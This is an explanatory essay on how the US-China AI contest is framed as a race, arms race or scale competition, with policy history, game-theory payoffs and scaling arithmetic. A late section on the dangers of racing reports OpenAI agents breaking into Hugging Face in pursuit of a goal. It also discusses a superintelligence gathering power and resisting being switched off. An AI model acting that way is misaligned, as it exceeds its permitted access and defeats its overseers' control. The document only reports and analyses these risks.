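# How the AI Contest Between the United States and China Is Described: Race, Scale, Swarm and the Power of Knowledge

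## How the contest came to be described as it is

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and each government treats its position against the other as a matter of national power. People disagree about what kind of contest this is. The most common word for it is "race", which American officials of both parties use routinely and many scholars reject. The choice of word matters because a government that believes it is in a race will spend, regulate and trade differently from one that believes it is competing for customers.

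Communication scholars call such a description a frame. In Robert Entman's widely used definition, which appears in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, framing means selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out. A speaker can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgment and recommend a remedy, sometimes all in one sentence. A frame need not contain anything false, because its effect comes from what the speaker emphasizes and omits.

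Many of the facts in this dispute concern compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Scaling means making models more capable by using more compute, data and parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and sells access. US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.

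American companies lead in AI chips, and much of the world wants to buy them. The Biden and Trump administrations responded with different policies. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the contest by the bank's geopolitics centre, traces President Biden's policy to two assumptions: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most mental work, was possible, and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got there first. If the contest is a race to AGI, every chip that reaches China helps the rival, so the sensible policy is to withhold chips. Biden's officials did so, and in January 2025 they proposed rules on access to compute for the whole world. President Trump rescinded those rules. His administration gave more weight to commercial leadership, and selling chips abroad helps the United States if the contest is about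 whose technology other countries build on. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that the new approach "actively promotes U.S. AI technology overseas" in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), CNAS's annotated copy of Trump's AI strategy.

In practice, the two presidents' policies overlapped. Trump's strategy also called for stronger enforcement of the export controls, and Biden also paid chipmakers to build factories in the United States. Factors other than framing influenced policy too. JPMorganChase counts China's control of much of the world's supply of critical minerals among the reasons Washington grew wary of a policy built on denial.

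### China's 2017 plan and the American "arms race"

The phrase "arms race" is much older than AI. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington research institute, traces it from the naval competition between Britain and its European rivals in the late nineteenth century, through German rearmament in the 1930s, to the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. Its use for AI and China is due in large part to events in the summer of 2017.

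On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. An English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), followed on 1 August. The plan had three steps. By 2020 China was to match the most advanced countries in AI and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025 it was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory, lead the world in some technologies and applications, and have a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion.

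The State Council's plan uses the language of rivalry. It called AI "a new focus of international competition", wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage", and spoke of occupying the "commanding heights" of the technology. The State Council presented this as a response to the major developed countries, which it said were already drawing up their own strategies. But a large part of the plan concerns an ageing population, health care, industrial upgrading, social control, and a list of research fields that includes swarm intelligence. The plan also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

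The 2030 goal drew most of the attention abroad. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, called it "attention-grabbing" and pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any target. According to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020), some Americans saw the plan as a sign of a new period of technological competition. On 8 August 2017, nineteen days after the plan's release, Wired published an article by Tom Simonite headlined "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race".

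*Contending Frames*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), measured how common such language became in the press. It searched for four frames in 125,567 news articles that mentioned AI. International competition was the most common, appearing 1,702 times, followed by a "world without work" (688), an "economic gold rush" (670) and "killer robots" (480). But only 3,207 of the articles, or 2.6 percent, used any of the four. Automated searches miss indirect wording, so the true share was probably higher. Even so, the count suggests that most journalism about AI in those years was not about a contest between great powers.

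The people who did use the competition frame tended to want action. *Mainframes*, an earlier CSET study, examined who invoked the frame to urge action and found that in the United States it was mainly people from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also identified technology companies and the defence establishment as the most vocal. Abroad, CSET found the French and Russian governments at the top of the list. China's absence from the top means little, since a sample drawn from outlets such as Reuters and the American site Defense One would include little of what Chinese officials told one another.

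*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that collects statements from both countries, quotes President Xi Jinping telling the Communist Party's Politburo in October 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". The notes Mark Zuckerberg had brought to the Senate in April of that year included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In a presidential debate in late 2019, the Democratic candidate Andrew Yang said the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now".

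People objected to the phrase almost as soon as it appeared. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could itself raise the risk of conflict and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, replied directly to Yang. They accepted that China was a serious competitor and wanted the United States to lead, but they could not see what "winning" would mean, because AI was a collection of techniques for tasks ranging from recognising objects to composing symphonies.

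### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next two years, American descriptions of the race shifted from the data and research budgets Yang had talked about to a single prize, AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for acquiring AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

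The theme continued after the change of president. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. Days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came closer to the best American models than many in Washington had thought possible. In March, OpenAI told the new administration that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and in May, Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race".

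Chinese officials also spoke of competition, but they used images of obstruction and terrain, which, unlike a race, have no finish line. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the progress of others. In February 2025, the computer scientist Gao Wen, writing in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers.

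That difference bears on who created the race frame. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the two critics of 2018, who concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The dated record fits this claim if it is read narrowly, as being about superintelligence and the lasting dominance it would bring. The record does not fit a broader claim that only Americans describe AI as a struggle between great powers, since the State Council did so in 2017.

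The race became the headline of American policy on 23 July 2025, when the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". It opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" and recalls that the country won the space race. The government's summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists three pillars: faster innovation, for which the White House wanted to remove regulation; infrastructure, above all electricity and data centres; and diplomacy, which covers both exports to allies and export controls. The Hill reported that month that observers outside government mostly agreed that the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it.

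Despite its headline, the plan contains several ideas about what decides the contest. It says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards, a claim about size and reach that doesn't depend on who finishes first. It also calls for leading open-weight models "founded on American values" and directs a federal agency to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, saw a tension between two of the plan's aims, because a government that announces its wish for dominance makes its allies nervous about building on its technology.

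China issued a policy document on AI governance in the same month. The political science essay *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, published in The Loop, treats the timing as deliberate and both texts more as bids to set the agenda than as immediate policy.

By 2026 the phrase had become so common in Congress that some members doubted it was useful. Mollenkamp reported in the Washington newspaper Roll Call (*Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*) that at a January hearing the Utah Republican Blake Moore called talk of winning the race "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it. In June the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge University published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays arguing against that frame. Its contributors include the war historian Lawrence Freedman, the digital entrepreneur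 Martha Lane Fox and the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro.

The two countries' leaders then began to speak of shared danger as well as rivalry. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Since then, the White House has used the term for all AI, while researchers still reserve it for systems far beyond human ability. On 19 November the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had again tightened its limits on chip exports to China shortly before. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation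 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the same talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control.

### Where the two countries stand in December 2026

The United States leads in frontier models, advanced chips and capital, while China has the stronger position in electricity supply and critical minerals. Estimates of the American lead in models change quickly. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described a shrinking gap. In September, Western experts generally put the lead at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026), a New York Times report. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described a Chinese lag that could reach nine months,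 under pressure from export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, by JPMorganChase's figures. China's open-weight models are gaining users around the world, and its government pushes harder for diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. The bank judges that the United States keeps a meaningful overall lead, but that China is gaining in the areas where a lead is hardest to reverse. Its analysts based this judgment on seven quite different dimensions, and someone who weighed them differently could reach another conclusion.

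Much of the disagreement over words comes from how people weigh different parts of the contest. Those who call it a race look at how many months separate the two countries' best models. Those who speak of scale count chips, power stations, money and users. Others describe China as a swarm of many firms that build on one another's open models and compete against a few American giants. Some analysts deny that the two countries have the same goal, and see the United States pursuing a breakthrough while China pursues wide use. Some writers in both countries see the contest as one over knowledge and ideas. They ask which political system is better at producing knowledge, and whose view of the world AI models carry abroad.

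## What it means to call the contest a race

Anyone who calls the contest over AI a race assumes that the United States and China want the same thing, that there is a finish line (a level of AI that settles the contest once somebody reaches it), that whoever reaches it first gains a lasting advantage, and that speed decides who gets there first. Officials seldom state these assumptions separately, but a person can accept some and reject others. Someone could think, for instance, that both countries want AGI but that neither could keep it to itself for long.

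In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing if most of what it does about frontier AI is meant to get it to AGI before others. Such a country has reason to avoid rules that slow its own developers, and reason to slow its rival's. This definition excludes a lot of ordinary competition. Countries compete over economic growth, for example, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the competition.

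### Four kinds of competition

Politicians use "race" and "arms race" almost interchangeably. Alvin Graylin, who spent decades helping American companies build technology businesses in China, distinguishes them in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. He also adds two more kinds of competition.

In a simple race, competitors try to be first to reach a set mark, such as the top score on a standard test of AI models, and one of them wins. In an arms race, each side tries to stay stronger than the other, keeps its methods secret and denies the other what it needs. Innovation races, such as Graylin's examples of robotics and clean energy, go on for many rounds and can have many winners. In a platform race, companies or countries try to get others to build on their technology, as software developers build on a cloud service or an open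 model. This race has no end, and success is measured by how widely the technology is adopted.

Only the simple race has a finish line. An arms race can run for decades without one, as the nuclear build-up did, because fear of falling behind is enough to keep it going. The American case for racing combines the secrecy and fear of an arms race with the single decisive moment of a simple race. Graylin thinks the United States puts most of its effort into these two kinds of competition, while China increasingly competes in innovation and platforms.

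Government documents are harder to classify. The White House called its action plan "Winning the Race", but the plan's claim about the largest AI ecosystem describes a platform race. In CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, James Lewis objects to the military comparison altogether, because AI is not a weapon and having advanced AI does not guarantee an advantage. He also asks how anyone would measure who is ahead. The contest over AI has dozens of partial measures, unlike a simple race, which has an obvious one.

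### The case for a finish line

The best argument for calling the contest a race comes from people who think it has an identifiable finish line. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough to make "complete world domination" possible, whether or not the holder uses it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of the contest, includes the same idea as an assumption that the country arriving second gets approximately nothing.

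AI could produce such a lead by speeding up research on AI itself. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines. If one country's AI becomes good enough to do the work of AI researchers, the country can run many copies of it day and night. The copies design a better system, which does the next round of research faster, and so on. Good called this an intelligence explosion. By the time a rival starts this process three months later, the leader may have made progress that would ordinarily take years. Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who want to prevent a race, write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be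 visible, because AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering behind new AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the idea into a strategy for the United States in June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*, uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate a decisive lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He then supposed that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, he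 thought, a lead of a few months might be sufficient. He expected the leader to be able to disarm even a nuclear power by finding its submarines and shooting down its missiles.

Aschenbrenner wrote that China would make an extraordinary effort once its leaders understood what was at stake, though he did not say it was already racing. He argued that it could win by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and stealing the algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories. He wanted Washington to plan for that.

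He also argued, in answer to people who worry about safety, that a two-year lead would let the United States spend six months during the intelligence explosion making sure it could control its own systems, while a two-month lead would leave no time to stop for anything. He thought an early treaty would not work because either side could break it in secret and win before the other caught up. He preferred to wait until an American victory was certain, then offer to share the peaceful benefits with China and leave its government alone in return for limits on dangerous uses.

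*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's later review of these forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, Aschenbrenner expected a wartime footing, but Washington made commercial deals and loosened export controls. Others shared his assumptions. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the beliefs that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give whoever built it lasting dominance became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release.

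They were expressed most officially in November 2024, when all twelve commissioners, from both parties, voted for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations is the Manhattan Project-like programme, which would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to be able to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of other customers'. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners the following February and noted that the idea suited the moment, since both parties wanted to outcompete China and neither Congress nor the new administration intended to regulate AI much.

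The short recommendation does not mention China or what any rival is doing. It also leaves the finish line unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Equalling people and beating the best of them at everything are very different achievements, possibly years apart, and anyone running a programme dedicated to racing would need to know which one counts as winning.

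### Whether a lead would last

A decisive strategic advantage might also depend on the size of the lead rather than on reaching a particular level of capability first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of AI capability. Dominance may require a gap as wide as that between level 30 and level 15, whereas supporters of racing tend to imagine a level at which AI gives its owner dominance over anyone one level below. If the wider gap is needed, the leader has to get far ahead and stay there, and the outcome depends on how fast the others catch up.

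Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that competitors catch up quickly because knowledge about AI leaks. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but its competitors now knew that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Anthropic says Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models through more than 16 million exchanges. If discoveries spread like this, a country that speeds up its own progress also speeds up its rival's.

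Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, admit that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest computer chips. These technologies depend on factories, capital and practical skill that nobody can copy from a paper. This exception complicates their argument, because companies train frontier models on huge numbers of chips made in such factories. A method can spread in four months and still be of limited use to a country without the hardware to apply it on a large scale.

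Theft is another way to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level would stop a determined, well-funded state. AI companies generally stand at level two or three, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that a huge lead is unlikely. Aschenbrenner agreed that the laboratories were easy to steal from, but concluded that the United States should lock them down.

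The record of the past two years doesn't settle the matter. Graylin reports that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three while Washington was tightening export controls, and takes this as a sign that denying China chips does not preserve a lead. The gap appears to have grown again since Graylin wrote. A lead that shrinks and then recovers does not look like one that compounds. But none of this happened during a full intelligence explosion, so it is weak evidence of what would happen in one.

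In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for detailed AI forecasts, addressed a related objection in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The objection is that technology rarely advances in sudden jumps, one project is unlikely to produce more inventions than the rest of the world combined, and slightly weaker rivals will join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo argued that gradual progress could still give one party a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison illustrates how this could happen without a sudden jump. If progress speeds up everywhere and the leader stays the same number of months ahead, its technological lead grows because each month brings more new technology.

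So a great deal depends on how fast AI capabilities change. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Short of this, he wrote, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that progress will be so fast. Each further gain from scaling has required multiplying the compute, and they expect hardware and electricity to limit even an AI that improves itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure. They accept that AI might find much more efficient algorithms, each of which helps find the next, and that large leads could follow if the gains don't shrink. But they argue that a country keeps its advantage only while it controls its AI, and that a faster intelligence explosion makes it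 more likely that nobody will control the AI.

Arbel and Tokson reason that a rival beaten in the AI race will recover unless the winner conquers it, wrecks its ability to do AI research, or threatens it with annihilation. They think policymakers should say so if that is what winning means. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years but did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One thought that attacking Soviet cities in the first year would have brought world domination. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

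Aschenbrenner hoped the deal he proposed would avoid such a choice. Rendall and his co-authors think it rests on too many assumptions. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States closed in on superintelligence. It would then have to accept American terms or lose a war without inflicting more harm than the United States could bear. The American government, holding unmatched power, would have to care about safety and not become a dictatorship itself.

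Sam Roggeveen, who directs the international security programme at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, used the history of the atomic bomb to ask when the word "race" fits. In *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published in January 2026, he writes that the Second World War would have ended very differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but that it is less clear that coming second, third or even fourth made much difference in the Cold War. Roggeveen argues that whether AI is a race therefore depends on whether it will be a weapon greater than nuclear weapons, and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage. He was responding to the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence and would rather speak of winning "the AI future"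 than of winning a race.

Roggeveen's test is useful because it can be applied to what governments do. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee. A government that thought it was in something like the Second World War would hardly have made that bargain. Rendall and his co-authors count such decisions as evidence that Washington has not consistently raced. They also doubt that China is racing, though that judgment depends on evidence about what China wants.

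### Speed and its dangers

Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, as saying that military AI is going to be a race and "therefore speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its makers or users intend.

One difficulty with calling the contest a race is that countries can be fast at different things. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) treats the decisive ability as putting AI to work across an economy while keeping the public's trust. Armed forces can also be slow to adopt AI. Graylin writes that the Pentagon can take more than a year to certify a model for its most sensitive work, and cites reports that officers planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Anthropic's Claude that was 20 months old. If those reports are right,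 certification took far longer than the gap between the two countries' best models. Somebody who expects an intelligence explosion could answer that the leader's AI would do its most important work inside the laboratory, before it needed military approval. Even so, the military would have to buy the AI's inventions, and factories would have to build them, before they could win a war.

Supporters of speed also argue that it doesn't reduce safety much, because researchers learn to align powerful systems by studying them, and going slower would delay that work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as much time with each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value, because a country that can't stop without falling behind gains little from learning that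 its models are dangerous.

In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung grouped the dangers of racing into three categories. The simplest danger is losing, since at most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race.

The second danger they describe is war. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a government that is losing ground may be tempted to let machines decide when to launch nuclear missiles. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count planes and missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. A country might also attack to stop its rival from gaining an unbeatable lead. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the measures a nuclear power can take to protect its weapons. Rendall and his co-authors answer that a government could still be quick to fire if it feared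 those measures would fail. They acknowledge that leaders might hesitate because superintelligence sounds like science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Taiwan, where a war is already possible, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Third, people could lose control of AI altogether. A system far more intelligent than people, with goals that differ from theirs, would have reasons to gather power and prevent anyone from switching it off. Racing makes this more likely because developers have less time and money for safety, and secrecy prevents the two countries from working on the problem together. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return, with officials accepting a more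 than ten percent chance of losing control because falling behind seems worse.

The evidence for these dangers differs. The argument about war draws on centuries of rivalry between states. Loss of control has no precedent, so the argument about it relies on theory, surveys of researchers and early signs in existing systems. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This shows that AI systems will break rules in pursuit of a goal, but it is far from showing that they would take over the world.

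In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they think nobody is close to knowing how to control such a system, so it makes no difference whether good or bad people build it. On that view, the race has an end, but reaching it first brings no benefit. Military writers who take the race seriously disagree about what to do. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, calls for the free world to both win the race and avert the existential risks. In Small Wars Journal's *The Code War* (2026), the US Air Force officer Emanuel Prodan accepts that a country that paused would leave itself vulnerable, but still argues that the United States and China have to cooperate.

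### An example with two players

A small game helps show how calling the contest a race affects a decision. Two countries, A and B, each choose to race or hold back without knowing what the other will choose. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

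If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 4 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the argument for racing before they criticise it.

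Suppose instead that a country racing alone gets 3 rather than 5, because a lead does not last or is hard to use. If B holds back, A does better to hold back too, since it gets 4 rather than 3. If B races, A still does better to race. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race, because in either case neither country gains by changing alone.

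A's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. Call that probability *p*. On average, A gets 4*p* by holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, by racing. Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is greater than 2/3.

The same calculation works for other prizes. If a lone racer gets *W*, and *W* is less than 4, A should hold back when *p* is greater than 2/(6 − *W*). A prize of 2 requires a probability above 50 percent, and a prize of 3.5 requires one above 80 percent. As the prize approaches 4, A has to be almost certain that B will hold back. Above 4, A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

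Describing the contest as a race affects both of these numbers. Saying that the winner will dominate the world raises the prize A expects, and saying that China is already racing lowers the probability A gives to Chinese restraint. Either change can be enough to make A race. Suppose the prize really is 3 and A puts the chance of restraint at 80 percent. Holding back is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If advisers persuade A that the chance is 50 percent, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so A races although nothing about AI has changed. B sees this and becomes more pessimistic too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy for this reason, and Arbel and Tokson make the same point about defensive measures that a rival mistakes for aggression.

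A supporter of the race frame can accept this arithmetic. If the prize really is 5, a country that holds back is making a mistake, and someone who tells its leaders so is informing them rather than frightening them. The example can't show how large the prize is, because that depends on whether a lead would last.

The danger of catastrophe is not always enough by itself to stop a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1 because of the risks. If a lone racer gets 3, holding back now requires only a one-half probability that the rival will hold back too. If a lone racer gets 5, though, A still races whatever B does, since 5 is more than the 4 it gets when both hold back, and 1 is more than the 0 it gets by holding back alone. In the next version of their table, they give a lone racer 3, the same as each country gets when both hold back, and conclude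 that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is never worse in that table and is better whenever the rival races, so a country with the slightest doubt about its rival would still race. Their case therefore depends heavily on a further argument, that a country's own restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back.

The danger fundamentally changes the game only if it makes a race between both countries worse than defeat, with a payoff below 0. A country that is sure its rival will race then does better by not racing. The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for this. One variable, from 0 to 1, represents the winner's advantage. Another represents the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, and it can exceed 1 because extinction may be far worse than subordination to a rival. When that harm is great enough, purely selfish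 countries can prefer a moratorium.

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong (2026) also argue that AI competition is more like a stag hunt, but for different reasons. They say that a race is typically over something that only one party can enjoy and that neither can easily keep from the other. They compare it to the contest in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. AI models differ on both counts. Their owners can shut people out, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, but one person's use does not prevent another's, and anyone can run DeepSeek's open models. In Babic and Wong's stag hunt, the stag is partly the avoidance of disastrous mistakes and partly the gain from trade.

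Babic and Wong are right about models as products. But in a race to superintelligence, people fear losing dominance, and two rivals cannot both dominate each other. The payoffs determine which game the countries are playing, whatever kind of good is at stake. Their description fits the example only if a lone racer gets less than 4, which someone who believes in a decisive strategic advantage would deny.

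Graylin also prefers the stag hunt, but in his version the stag is superintelligence, which the United States pursues alone, and the hares are practical uses of AI, which China collects. He adds that the prisoner's dilemma is misleading because the two countries interact repeatedly and can watch each other. Cooperation can survive in a repeated game if each side cares enough about later rounds and can punish cheating. But a decisive strategic advantage would eliminate the later rounds, so this argument too is convincing only to people who already doubt that one country can gain such an advantage.

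Two proposals could change the numbers without settling that dispute. Rendall and his co-authors recommend that the United States share what it learns about alignment, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want agreements with verification and penalties. Inspections would give each country better grounds for believing that the other was holding back, and penalties would reduce what either could gain by racing alone.

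## Scale as the measure of who leads

Some people who want the United States to lead in AI measure the contest by size, above all by compute, rather than by who reaches a finish line first. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI infrastructure "will shape the global balance of power" and that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. A country holds this kind of lead for as long as it keeps building more than its rival, with no final moment of victory.

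### Why compute counts

The belief in size comes from a regularity that developers noticed in language models. A model in training predicts the next word of a text over and over, and its loss measures how badly it does so. As developers increase the compute, along with the data and the number of parameters, the loss falls smoothly:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute spent on training, and a and b are constants found by experiment. OpenAI researchers put b at about 0.05 in 2020. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11 percent. Another tenfold increase takes 11 percent off what remains, for a total fall of about 21 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

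These figures help explain why AI companies spend so much, since each 11 percent fall in loss takes about ten times as much compute as the one before. They are less useful for judging power, because loss is an average over all the words in a text, most of them easy to predict. Such a fall could mean slightly smoother prose or a new ability to finish a difficult proof. The relationship between compute and loss also holds only for a fixed way of building models, and a better way gives a lower loss from the same compute.

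Still, because compute is reliably linked to quality, officials can estimate who leads by counting the chips, electricity and money that compute depends on. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, which adds that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. Epoch AI's newsletter *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

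The same reasoning supports export controls. If better models need more compute, and compute needs advanced chips, a government that controls the supply of chips can hold back its rival's models. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making chips. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe this as the first of two shocks to Chinese developers that autumn. The second was ChatGPT. The chip restriction limits the compute that Chinese companies can buy now, but it would lose its force once China's own factories caught up if the equipment restriction did not also limit what they can make later.

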